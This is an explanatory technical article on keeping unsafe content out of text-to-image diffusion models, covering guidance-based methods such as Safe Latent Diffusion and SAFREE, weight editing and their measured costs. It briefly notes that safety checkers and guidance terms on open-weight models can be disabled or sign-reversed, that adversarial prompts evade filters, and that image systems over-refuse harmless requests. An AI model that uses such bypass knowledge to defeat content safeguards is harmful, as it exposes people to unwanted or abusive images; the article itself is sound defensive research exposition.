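# Safe generation and concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models

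## How a diffusion model draws from a prompt, and where unsafe content can be stopped

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Most safety research on such models uses Stable Diffusion, whose developers published its weights (the network's learned numbers) in 2022. Diffusion models can draw nearly anything that their training pictures contained, including nudity, gore, real people's faces and company-owned characters. Researchers working on safe generation try to keep chosen things out of the pictures without spoiling the rest.

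*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for removing concepts, uses the prompt "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" as an example of what a developer has to decide. The developer can let the model draw the mouse, refuse the request, return a blank image, or return a picture of somebody else eating a burger, with or without an explanation. Ren and colleagues think the burger should still appear, since only the character is unwanted. The character matters to a developer for legal reasons. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were still pursuing a copyright suit against the image-generation company Midjourney in a California federal court, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Developers can't make the decision by hand for each picture, because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone,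 according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### From the prompt to the picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it works on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An encoder network shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from that grid. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the grid is eight times smaller than the picture on each side and holds four numbers per cell. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture therefore shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

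To train the part that draws, the developers take the latent of a training picture and add a known dose of random noise. The network then has to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the picture's caption. Training adjusts the weights to make the following error as small as possible on average:

$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at noise level $t$, and $c$ is the encoded caption. The caption helps the network predict the noise. If the caption mentions Mickey Mouse, a network trained on many pictures of him can better separate the noise in a grey blur from the outline of an ear. The model learns the character during this training, without a separate lesson, and what it learns can't be traced to one place.

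Drawing a new picture reverses the process. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the same sequence:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses the ready-made encoder of CLIP, a model that its makers trained to match pictures with captions.
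2. The program fills the latent grid with random noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in the grid, given the prompt's vectors, and the program subtracts a part of it.
4. The program repeats the prediction and subtraction, typically around fifty times.
5. The decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

The early denoising steps determine the image's composition, and the later steps add detail. A safety measure that acts during generation therefore changes more of the image the earlier it starts.

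### Classifier-free guidance

The network's prediction on its own follows the prompt rather loosely, so nearly all practical uses of these models strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). Earlier methods steered generation with a separate image classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans removed the need for the classifier by deleting the caption from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise with and without a prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share was 10%.

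At every step of drawing, the program obtains both predictions and combines them. In the notation of Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the formula is:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c_p) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \right)$$

- $z_t$ is the noisy latent at the current step.
- $c_p$ is the encoded prompt.
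- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$ is the prediction with the prompt.
- $s_g$ is the guidance scale, a number that the user or developer sets.
- $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the combined prediction, from which the program works out how much noise to subtract.

The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and $s_g$ multiplies it. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, while the sample code from CompVis uses 7.5. If the network predicts 0.2 for one grid cell without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, well above both predictions. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is $s_g - 1$. They found that more guidance makes each picture better but the set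 of pictures less varied.

This step is simple arithmetic done outside the network, so a developer can add another term that pushes the picture away from a text such as "nudity". Safe Latent Diffusion is based on this idea. Anyone who runs the code can also remove the term.

### Cross-attention

The words of the prompt reach the picture through the network's cross-attention layers. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places these layers at several levels of resolution, so the prompt acts on the broad layout as well as on small regions. Each layer holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that do nothing except process text. They turn the vector $c$ of each token into a key and a value:

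$$k = W_k c, \qquad v = W_v c$$

A third matrix turns the picture's features at each location into a query, $q$. The layer multiplies the query with the key of every token, and a function called softmax converts the results into shares that add up to one. With $K$ and $V$ for the keys and values of all tokens together, and $d$ for the length of a key, the output at that location is:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{qK^T}{\sqrt{d}} \right) V$$

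Each location receives a weighted mixture of the tokens' values. Where a round black ear is forming, the query may match the key of "Mickey" best, in which case the value of "Mickey" dominates the mixture. Lower in the picture, the value of "burger" may dominate instead. A word's key therefore controls where in the picture it has influence, and its value controls what it contributes there.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, focus on $W_k$ and $W_v$ for this reason. If a developer changes the two matrices so that "Mickey Mouse" produces the keys and values of plain "mouse", the prompt should yield an ordinary mouse without changes to the rest of the network. But the same matrices process every other word too, so a change made for one name can also shift the keys and values of words with similar embeddings.

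### Why Stable Diffusion can draw unsafe images

The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a collection of image and caption pairs from the web. LAION's creators labelled images that were likely to be inappropriate but left them in the collection so that researchers could study them. Schramowski and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's developers also chose not to exclude these images. The developers trained the model on the English portion, which has over 2.32 billion pairs, and then on subsets selected for high resolution and attractive appearance. CompVis acknowledges that the data contain adult material and that the model is not fit for products without further safety measures. The developers also did not remove duplicates, and they observed that the model had memorised some of the repeated images, which is a separate copyright problem.

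Stable Diffusion can produce nudity that the user didn't ask for. Schramowski and colleagues prompted it with the name of a country followed by the word "body", for 50 countries, and generated 100 images for each. A classifier called NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of the images overall and in more than 75% of those for Japan. The training data was skewed in the same way. Of the 100 LAION images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. The researchers chose an ambiguous phrase on purpose, so these percentages don't show how often nudity appears in everyday use, but they do make it hard to blame the user for the explicit images.

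### Five places to intervene

To stop unsafe content, a developer can act on the training data, the prompt, the guidance, the weights or the finished image. Changes to the guidance or the weights count as concept erasure, which means changing a trained model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a target concept. The target can be nudity, one person's face, a character or an artist's style.

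Filtering the training data addresses unsafe content at its source, since a model has trouble drawing what it never trained on. But it requires retraining. CompVis puts the training of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and a developer who discovers a problem after release would have to repeat it. Filtering can also be incomplete. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images from its training set, though not from that of its text encoder. Schramowski and colleagues still found the slant from the country experiment in the new model, and more of it than in version 1.4 with their own method, Safe Latent Diffusion, switched on. Gandikota and colleagues cite cases in which removing one kind of undesired content exposed another or introduced new biases. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from nudity by using what the model has learned about nudity, so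 Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such material. Their advice suits a developer who keeps control of the guidance much better than one who publishes the weights.

A prompt filter checks the request before any drawing starts. It takes little compute, requires no change to the model, and lets the service tell the user what was wrong. Lists of bad words make poor filters. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users that were likely to give inappropriate pictures, and an automatic toxicity rating flagged only 1.5% of them. Classifiers labelled 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from these prompts as inappropriate. Some of those labels were false alarms, but far too few to explain the difference. A word list can also miss a request for Mickey Mouse, because a user can describe a cartoon mouse with round ears and red shorts without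 typing the name. A language model that assesses the whole request can do better, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check of this kind that runs before the image generator.

Guidance needs no training either, and a developer can set it weak for an adult artist and strong for a child. Because it acts while the picture is forming, it can in principle remove one element and leave the others in place. Each additional text to steer away from requires another prediction at every step, which slows generation. A larger drawback, which Ren and colleagues raise about all methods of this type, is that users can disable them if the model's weights are public.

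Changing the weights avoids that problem, because the change is distributed with the model. Developers usually make the model draw a harmless anchor concept in place of the target. They do this either by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, or by computing new weights directly from a formula. Gandikota and colleagues' computation takes less than a minute. Both methods risk damaging the model's ability to draw other things, since the weights for the target also serve other concepts. A determined user can also train the target back in.

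An output checker examines the finished image, so it can catch unsafe content even when the prompt was innocent. The model card *Stable Diffusion v1-4* explains that the checker shipped with Stable Diffusion compares the image with a fixed, deliberately hidden list of concepts in CLIP's representation. If the checker finds a match, it returns a black image. It cannot repair an image, and it can reject one only after all the computation to generate it is done. When the code is public, users can turn the checker off with a small edit. Schramowski and colleagues entered prompts they knew would trigger the checker into the public website lexica.art, which generated the images apparently without restriction.

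Whether a developer can rely on blocking depends largely on who holds the weights. OpenAI keeps its own, so it can. It tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts it had designed to break its rules. For the sexual prompts, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release, produced a harmless image in 10.4% of cases, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image was shown in 0.52%. Almost all of the protection in that category came from blocking, and someone with a private copy of the model could run it without the blocker.

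Because Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of its FLUX models, it has to put more of its safety effort into the model itself. For FLUX.2 [dev], a rectified-flow transformer (the newer design, which predicts a velocity instead of noise), the model card *FLUX.2 [dev]* lists filtered training data, several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress concepts, and a licence that obliges users to run filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the FLUX.2 models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. An outside firm ran the tests, which covered sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child abuse. The tests did not measure what happens when users retrain the model, which matters most for public weights because the company cannot recall the copies if somebody finds a way round the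 safeguards.

### What an intervention can cost

Kim and Qi define erasure as successful when a prompt that names the target concept does not produce an image typical of it. A black square would meet this definition, which does not require the image to include anything else the user wanted. Losing those other things is the drawback of safe generation.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it looks unsafe. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how often this happened with the image generator in GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time. With filters on prompts and outputs, 4.5% of the test conversations ended in a forbidden image, and the system refused 5.9% of the permitted requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model itself refuse, forbidden images fell by 1.6 percentage points, to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose by 8.5 points, to 14.4%. The conversations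 came from testers who were trying to get past the safeguards, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals.

Silent alteration means returning an image with requested harmless content removed or changed, without telling the user. Ren and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Iron Man looking at fireworks beside a lake. After a fine-tuning method had erased Iron Man, the fireworks disappeared too. Users don't learn that they ran into a rule, as they would from a refusal, so they may conclude that the model draws badly.

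Collateral forgetting is the loss of a model's ability to draw concepts that the developer did not mean to erase. For example, a model that has unlearned Mickey Mouse may also draw other mice less well, which would affect every user of that copy, including those with no interest in Mickey Mouse.

Researchers usually track general damage to a model with two numbers, one of which is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses features extracted by an image-recognition network to measure how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Using captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, Gandikota and colleagues recorded an FID of 14.49 for the original Stable Diffusion and 72.40 for a copy with 500 artists erased.

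The CLIP score uses the CLIP model to measure the similarity between an image and a text, and higher is better. In the same test it fell from 31.32 to 21.06, which means the damaged copy's images largely no longer matched their captions.

Both numbers are averages over thousands of everyday scenes. They reliably show when a model has collapsed, but a copy that can no longer draw one character or one breed of dog can score almost exactly as well as the original.

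## Steering generation away from unsafe content: Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues built Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It extends classifier-free guidance, which combines two noise predictions at every step, one made without a prompt and one made with the user's prompt. SLD adds a third prediction, made with a text that describes unsafe content, and steers the image away from that prediction.

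### Negative prompts

Many image programs offer a simpler tool, the negative prompt, in which the user types what the picture should not contain. The program puts the prediction for that text where the no-prompt prediction would normally stand:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) + s_g \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) \right)$$

Here $c_S$ is the encoded unwanted text, and the other symbols mean the same as in the guidance formula. Each step still takes only two predictions, so a negative prompt adds no time. But it acts on the whole picture at every step, whether or not anything unsafe was forming. *SafeCFG* (2024) attributes the lower quality of harmless images to this uniform strength. Schramowski and colleagues also object that if the developer uses the negative prompt for safety, users can no longer use it for their own purposes.

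### The procedure

With SLD, the developer also starts by describing what is unwanted. Schramowski and colleagues use one list of twenty terms for everything, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "drug use" and "weapons", and took the idea from the content rules of services such as DALL-E. A developer can shorten the list or add a name such as "Mickey Mouse". The program then does the following at each denoising step:

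1. The network makes its three predictions.
2. For each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent, the program subtracts the unsafe prediction from the prompt's prediction. If the result is below a threshold, it treats that number as heading towards unsafe content.
3. It gives those numbers a weight of up to 1, and all others a weight of 0.
4. It multiplies the weight by the difference between the unsafe and the no-prompt prediction. Together with a momentum term, this makes up the safety term.
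5. Once a warm-up period is over, it subtracts the safety term inside the guidance formula.

In symbols, the combined prediction is:

$$\bar{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma_t \right)$$

$$\gamma_t = \mu \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \right) + s_m \nu_t$$

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

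$$\phi = s_S \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) \right)$$

- $\gamma_t$ is the safety term at step $t$.
- $\mu$ is the weight, which the program computes separately for each number in the latent.
- $\lambda$ is the threshold.
- $s_S$ is the safety guidance scale.
- $\nu_t$ is the momentum, and $s_m$ sets how much of it counts.

The paper prints the weight as $\max(1, |\phi|)$ in both its equation and its appendix pseudo-code, but this must be a slip for $\min(1, |\phi|)$. Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid artefacts, and that a larger $s_S$ only raises the number of values set to 1. Both statements are consistent only with a minimum. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), which proposes a rival method, likewise describes SLD's scale as always smaller than the ordinary guidance scale.

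Suppose that, for one latent value, the network predicts 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.295 for the unsafe text. With a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. SLD's Medium setting has a threshold of 0.01 and a safety scale of 1,000. The prompted and unsafe predictions differ by 0.005, which is below the threshold, so SLD applies the safety term. Multiplying the difference by the safety scale gives $\phi$ = 5, and the program clips the weight to 1. Without momentum, the safety term is then 0.195, and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.195) = 0.1375, close to the prediction without a prompt. The formula as printed would give a weight of 5 and a result of about −5.7.

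Now suppose the unsafe prediction is 0.20, clearly different from the prompt's prediction. The difference of 0.10 is above Medium's threshold, so the number stays at 1.60. Max has a threshold of 1.0, so it still treats the number as unsafe and lowers it to 0.85. This removes half of the prompt's effect even though the two predictions differ. A wide threshold alters harmless content in this way. A negative prompt also changes the number in both cases, to 0.33 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

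Even a narrow threshold can let much of the latent through, because the test uses the signed difference between the two predictions. A number in the latent passes whenever the prompt's prediction is below the unsafe one, no matter how far below. If the differences are spread evenly around zero, about half of the latent passes at a threshold of 0, even for a harmless prompt.

The warm-up and the momentum affect when the safety term acts. During the warm-up the program computes the term but doesn't apply it, so that the composition can form as the user asked. The momentum is a running average of past safety terms:

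$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m) \gamma_t$$

The momentum starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up. A larger $\beta_m$ makes it change more slowly. If the same element of the noise estimate keeps moving towards unsafe content, the momentum approaches the safety term, which then grows to $1/(1 - s_m)$ times its value without momentum, or 1.43 times for Medium and twice for Strong and Max. Schramowski and colleagues included momentum for unsafe content that fills much of the picture and has already taken shape by the end of the warm-up.

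### The four settings

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings of increasing strength.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It can suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images while leaving it in an oil painting, for example. Medium tends to cover a nude figure with a bikini, and Strong and Max with something closer to a dress.

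Unlike the other three configurations, Max uses a threshold, scale and warm-up outside the ranges that Schramowski and colleagues recommend (a threshold up to 0.03, a scale from 100 to 3,000, and 5 to 20 warm-up steps). They note that it often behaves like a negative prompt. They suggest it for sensitive uses, such as products for children, and advise running an output checker as well.

### What the original tests found

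Schramowski and colleagues ran their main test on I2P, their collection of 4,703 user prompts, generating ten images per prompt. They measured image quality with FID on COCO captions. They also paid people to compare pairs of images, one made with SLD and one without, and choose which was of higher quality and which matched the caption better.

| Setting | Inappropriate images on I2P | FID | Quality at least as good | Match to caption at least as good |
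|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 39% | 14.43 | – | – |
| Negative prompt | 18% | – | – | – |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| SLD Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

The reduction is large, and probably larger than measured, because most of the 9% that remain under Max are false alarms by the classifiers. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompts protect less well than SLD, which is true for Strong and Max. But Medium does no better than a negative prompt and needs an extra prediction at every step, so its advantage must come from changing the images less.

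Averages also don't show how bad the worst prompts are. Someone who tries 25 of the I2P prompts on the original model can expect at least one to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time. With the Max setting, the figure is still 60%, although false alarms inflate it.

According to the paper, SLD has no adverse effect on overall image quality, but this is inconsistent with the FID, which rises with every setting and ends 30% higher. That loss is mild compared with the FID of 72.40 that Gandikota and colleagues recorded after erasing 500 artists. The user study is weaker support than it seems, because the percentages in the table include people who had no preference. If the two sets of images were equally good and 26% of the answers were ties, the result would be 63%.

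The more detailed user results in the appendix show that people moved from having no preference to preferring the SLD images as the setting got stronger. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that the guided images looked more cheerful, and they mention happy pets. If so, both measurements can be right, because each picture may look fine, or even nicer, while the set as a whole drifts away from real photographs and from what users asked for. For example, a user who wanted an ordinary dog might get a cheerful one without being told that the image had been changed.

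SLD also reduced the bias in the "country body" experiment. With the Strong setting, the share of explicit images fell from 35% to 9.25% on average, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan. Some bias remained, since the countries with the highest shares before SLD still tended to have the highest afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

Guidance and data filtering work better together than either does alone. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data, produced explicit images in 12% of cases in the same experiment, and in 6% with SLD added. Across all of I2P, filtering did not lower the rate of inappropriate images (40%, against 39% for version 1.4), because most of the prompts concern violence, hate and other things that the filter did not target. Adding SLD reduced the rate from 40% to 10%.

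### Changing the prompt's vectors: SAFREE

SLD compares whole predictions, without identifying which words in the prompt lead to unsafe content. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looks for those words. It starts from the space spanned by the embeddings (the text encoder's vectors) of some unsafe keywords. For each token of the prompt, it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe space. If the distance is unusually large, the omitted token was what brought the prompt close to that space.

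Take "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", with the character's name as the keyword. Without "Mickey", the rest of the prompt should move away from the keyword, so SAFREE flags that token. Without "burger", the rest should move closer, so "burger" stays as it is. SAFREE then replaces the embedding $p$ of each flagged token with:

$$P_I (I - P_C)\, p$$

The factor $(I - P_C)$ removes the part of the vector that lies in the unsafe space. $P_I$ then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings. Replacing the flagged tokens with an empty embedding reduced nudity about as well as this projection but produced slightly worse images, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the disrupted structure of the prompt.

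The number of denoising steps that use the changed embeddings depends on how much the projection altered the prompt. With the published constants, the formula gives five steps when the projection changes almost nothing and seven when the old and new embeddings are unrelated. A last component dampens some coarse features in the latent.

Yoon and colleagues ran I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found nudity in 17.8% of the images with no safeguard, 11.5% with SLD's Max setting and 3.4% with SAFREE. SAFREE's images were also closer to the original model's than SLD Max's were. An image took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE and 9.82 with SLD, compared with 6.78 for a model with edited weights, which needs only the usual two predictions. SAFREE can also be used with newer designs such as Stable Diffusion 3, a rectified-flow transformer. There it cut the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts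 (prompts that attackers optimise to get past safeguards) from 52.8% to 16.5%, and of another from 64.6% to 43.0%.

SAFREE can also weaken styles it isn't meant to remove. In a test on artists' styles, it was set to remove Van Gogh's, and GPT-4o then recognised his style in 35% of the pictures that should have had it, down from 95%. SLD's Medium setting left that figure at 95%. But SAFREE also reduced recognition of the other artists from 95% to 85%, and it changed their pictures about three times as much as SLD did on a measure of visual difference.

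### Steering away from example images

Diffusion models can produce unwanted content that the prompt never mentions. For example, given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitates Munch's *The Scream*. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) steers generation away from a set of images instead of a text. With four versions of *The Scream* as the set, the model still drew Barbie but no longer imitated the painting's style.

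At each step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one. This estimate, $E_{\text{data}}$, is an average over all the pictures that the noise might be hiding, safe and unsafe. If the safe and unsafe parts have known shares, simple algebra recovers the safe average:

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \beta^* \left( E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}} \right)$$

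The weight $\beta^*$ is the probability that the noisy image will become an unsafe picture divided by the probability that it will become a safe one. If the probability of an unsafe picture is 20%, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Kim and colleagues estimate $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ as a weighted average of the example images, in which those that best fit the current noisy image count most.

They argue that SLD's weight changes in the wrong direction, since $|\phi|$ grows as the prompt and the unsafe text become less similar, when the danger is smaller. The criticism is correct but matters little in practice. At the Medium setting, the weight reaches its maximum of 1 once the two predictions differ by 0.001, so for most of the latent it is either 0 or 1.

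Their guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Computing the exact $\beta^*$ would require a comparison with the entire training set at every step, so they use a rough substitute and tune its strength by hand. They tested their method on MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts that don't explicitly mention nudity. SLD alone let through 88.1% of them, and adding their method reduced this to 48.1%. Adding it to SAFREE reduced the rate from 60.1% to 46.9%. The gain was smaller on a wider range of harms, and for hate and shocking content the combination with SLD did slightly worse than SLD alone. On Stable Diffusion 3, their method cut the success rate of another adversarial set from 30.4% to 20.3%.

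With 515 examples, the extra computation takes only 0.02 seconds per image. But the developer has to collect and keep unsafe images, and using more of them gave better protection. Collecting and keeping images of child abuse would be a crime in most countries.

### When to intervene

Safe Denoisers act only in roughly the first fifth of the denoising process. Applied late, an average of unsafe images merely adds noise to the fine details. SLD does the opposite and waits for the composition to form. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, offer a mathematical argument for acting early. They first show that Safe Denoisers and a similar method, Shielded Diffusion, both follow from one rule that pushes the sample away from a set of unsafe examples. They then prove that the sample will be safe by a deadline $s_c$ if its starting position and the following sum are together large enough:

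$$\int_0^{s_c} e^{\int_u^{s_c} L(\tau)\, d\tau}\, \beta(u)\, du$$

Time $u$ runs forward from pure noise, $\beta(u)$ is the strength of the push at time $u$, and $L$ limits how strongly the model's own movement can act near the border of the unsafe region. The exponential is largest at the start, so the same push has more effect the earlier it comes. If $L$ is constant at 2 and the deadline is 0.5, a push at the start has 2.7 times the effect of the same push at the deadline. After the deadline, the developer can switch the guidance off, provided the model doesn't drift back into the unsafe region by itself.

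The proof assumes that the model's own movement is weak near the border, which Kim and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. It also gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that late guidance must fail. But results on FLUX, discussed below, support their argument. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps achieved 86% of the reduction in nudity achieved by correcting all 28.

Steering early changes more of the image, though. Like SLD, the method in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses the early steps to preserve the overall scene and the later ones to remove the unsafe part. It does this by blending two generations that start from the same noise, one for the user's prompt and one for a safe alternative such as "full clothing". A developer has reason to start late if keeping the scene matters most, and early if safety does.

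The early window is a problem for generators that need only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) notes that Safety-Guided Flow normally acts in the first 20% of the process, but in a four-step model no step falls within that window. The guidance then has to cover the whole process, and its strength has to be retuned. Guo and Du (2026) report in *VSF* that negative prompts also often fail to remove the named concept in few-step models. Their alternative flips the sign of the attention values that come from the negative prompt.

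### Where to intervene

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for choosing both when and where to steer generation. The method divides a broad concept into families. For example, sexual content includes naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Each family has unsafe keywords, example images and a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

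At each step, the program compares the direction the prompt is pushing the picture with the direction of the unsafe concept. Once the two are similar enough, it turns guidance on and leaves it on. The cross-attention layers then show which parts of the picture respond to each family's keywords and images. The program assigns each of these parts to the family that fits it best, and moves only these parts away from the unsafe text and towards the safe counterpart.

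Kil and colleagues tested the method on the 60 I2P prompts with the highest toxicity scores in each of seven categories. On average 73.6% of the images were acceptable, compared with 54.5% for SAFREE, 39.5% for SLD Max and 35.0% for the unprotected model. When they removed the timing rule and steered at every step, the average fell to 63.8% and the pictures matched their prompts less well. On Stable Diffusion 3 the acceptable share rose from 41.2% to 65.0%.

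A vision-language model did the judging, using a scheme that Kil and colleagues designed. The model agreed with human judges in 83% of cases overall but only 70% for harassment, so the differences in that category are less certain. The families also need some preparation and tuning for each new concept.

### Switching off internal features: SAeUron

Another group of methods changes the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on during generation. A single activation usually mixes many concepts, so *SAeUron* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable. To erase a concept, *SAeUron* suppresses the features linked to it during generation, without changing the model's weights.

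This makes an erasure easier to inspect, because the developer can see which features it changes. It slows generation by about 10%, much less than SLD's extra prediction does. But the autoencoder has to be trained first, and the results depend heavily on its quality. SAeUron can erase some concepts that were missing from the autoencoder's training, though with lower accuracy. Two successors try to tie features more firmly to concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that separates the features by concept.

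### Differential Vector Erasure for FLUX

FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move from noise towards a picture. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, adapt guidance to this design. At each step the model predicts one velocity for the user's prompt, one for the target concept and one for an anchor concept. To remove Van Gogh's style, the target is "a painting by Van Gogh" and the anchor is "a painting". Subtracting the target's velocity from the anchor's gives a vector $\Delta v$ that points from the unwanted concept to the harmless one. The program then measures how far the user's velocity runs along it:

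$$s = \frac{v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

A clearly negative $s$ means that the picture is moving towards the target. Only when $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$ does the program correct the velocity:

$$v_{\text{corr}} = v_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, (\tau - s)\, \frac{\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the strength of the erasure. Zhang and colleagues use a strength of 3 and a threshold of −15. If $s$ is −10, there is no correction. If $s$ is −20, the correction is 3 × 5 = 15, which raises $s$ to −5. The threshold is slightly negative because $s$ varies around zero even for unrelated prompts.

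On FLUX.1-dev with the I2P prompts, a detector found 605 exposed body parts without protection and 146 with the method, while the FID rose only slightly, from 21.32 to 21.70. At a lower strength, applying the correction unconditionally left only 22 exposed body parts but nearly doubled the FID to 41.54. With the condition on $s$ and a threshold of 0, the count was 155 and the FID was 21.91.

The main drawback is slower generation. An image takes 16.4 seconds instead of 5.5 because each step requires extra predictions for the target and the anchor. Correcting only the first eight steps takes 8.6 seconds and leaves 212 exposed body parts. Computing $\Delta v$ in advance removes nearly all the delay, but it leaves 226 exposed parts and raises the FID to 25.27.

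Zhang and colleagues describe their method as the first of its kind designed for such models and write that earlier guidance methods transfer poorly to them. Published results on Stable Diffusion 3 are mixed. SAFREE worked well there in its developers' own tests, but Kil and colleagues found that it raised the share of acceptable images on I2P only from 41.2% to 47.9%.

### When to choose guidance, and how it fails

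Guidance suits a developer who runs the model on its own servers and can change the unsafe text there in minutes, without changing the weights. If the weights are published, users can delete the extra term, and Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse its sign to generate mainly inappropriate pictures. They also warn that the method could be used for censorship, and urge anyone who uses it to state openly which content it suppresses.

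A developer can detect unwanted changes by generating each image twice from the same starting noise, once with safety guidance and once without. Any difference must come from the guidance. On harmless prompts, the two images should be nearly identical. If a pet looks happier or the composition shifts, the threshold is too high or the guidance starts too early.

On unsafe prompts, steering may change the image too little, producing a bikini where the developer wanted ordinary clothes, for example. It may also leave the image unchanged, often because the unsafe text does not describe what the picture contains. Listing more kinds of harm can make the results worse. When Kil and colleagues used SAFREE to remove seven kinds of harm at once instead of one at a time, its acceptable share on I2P fell from 54.5% to 41.9%.

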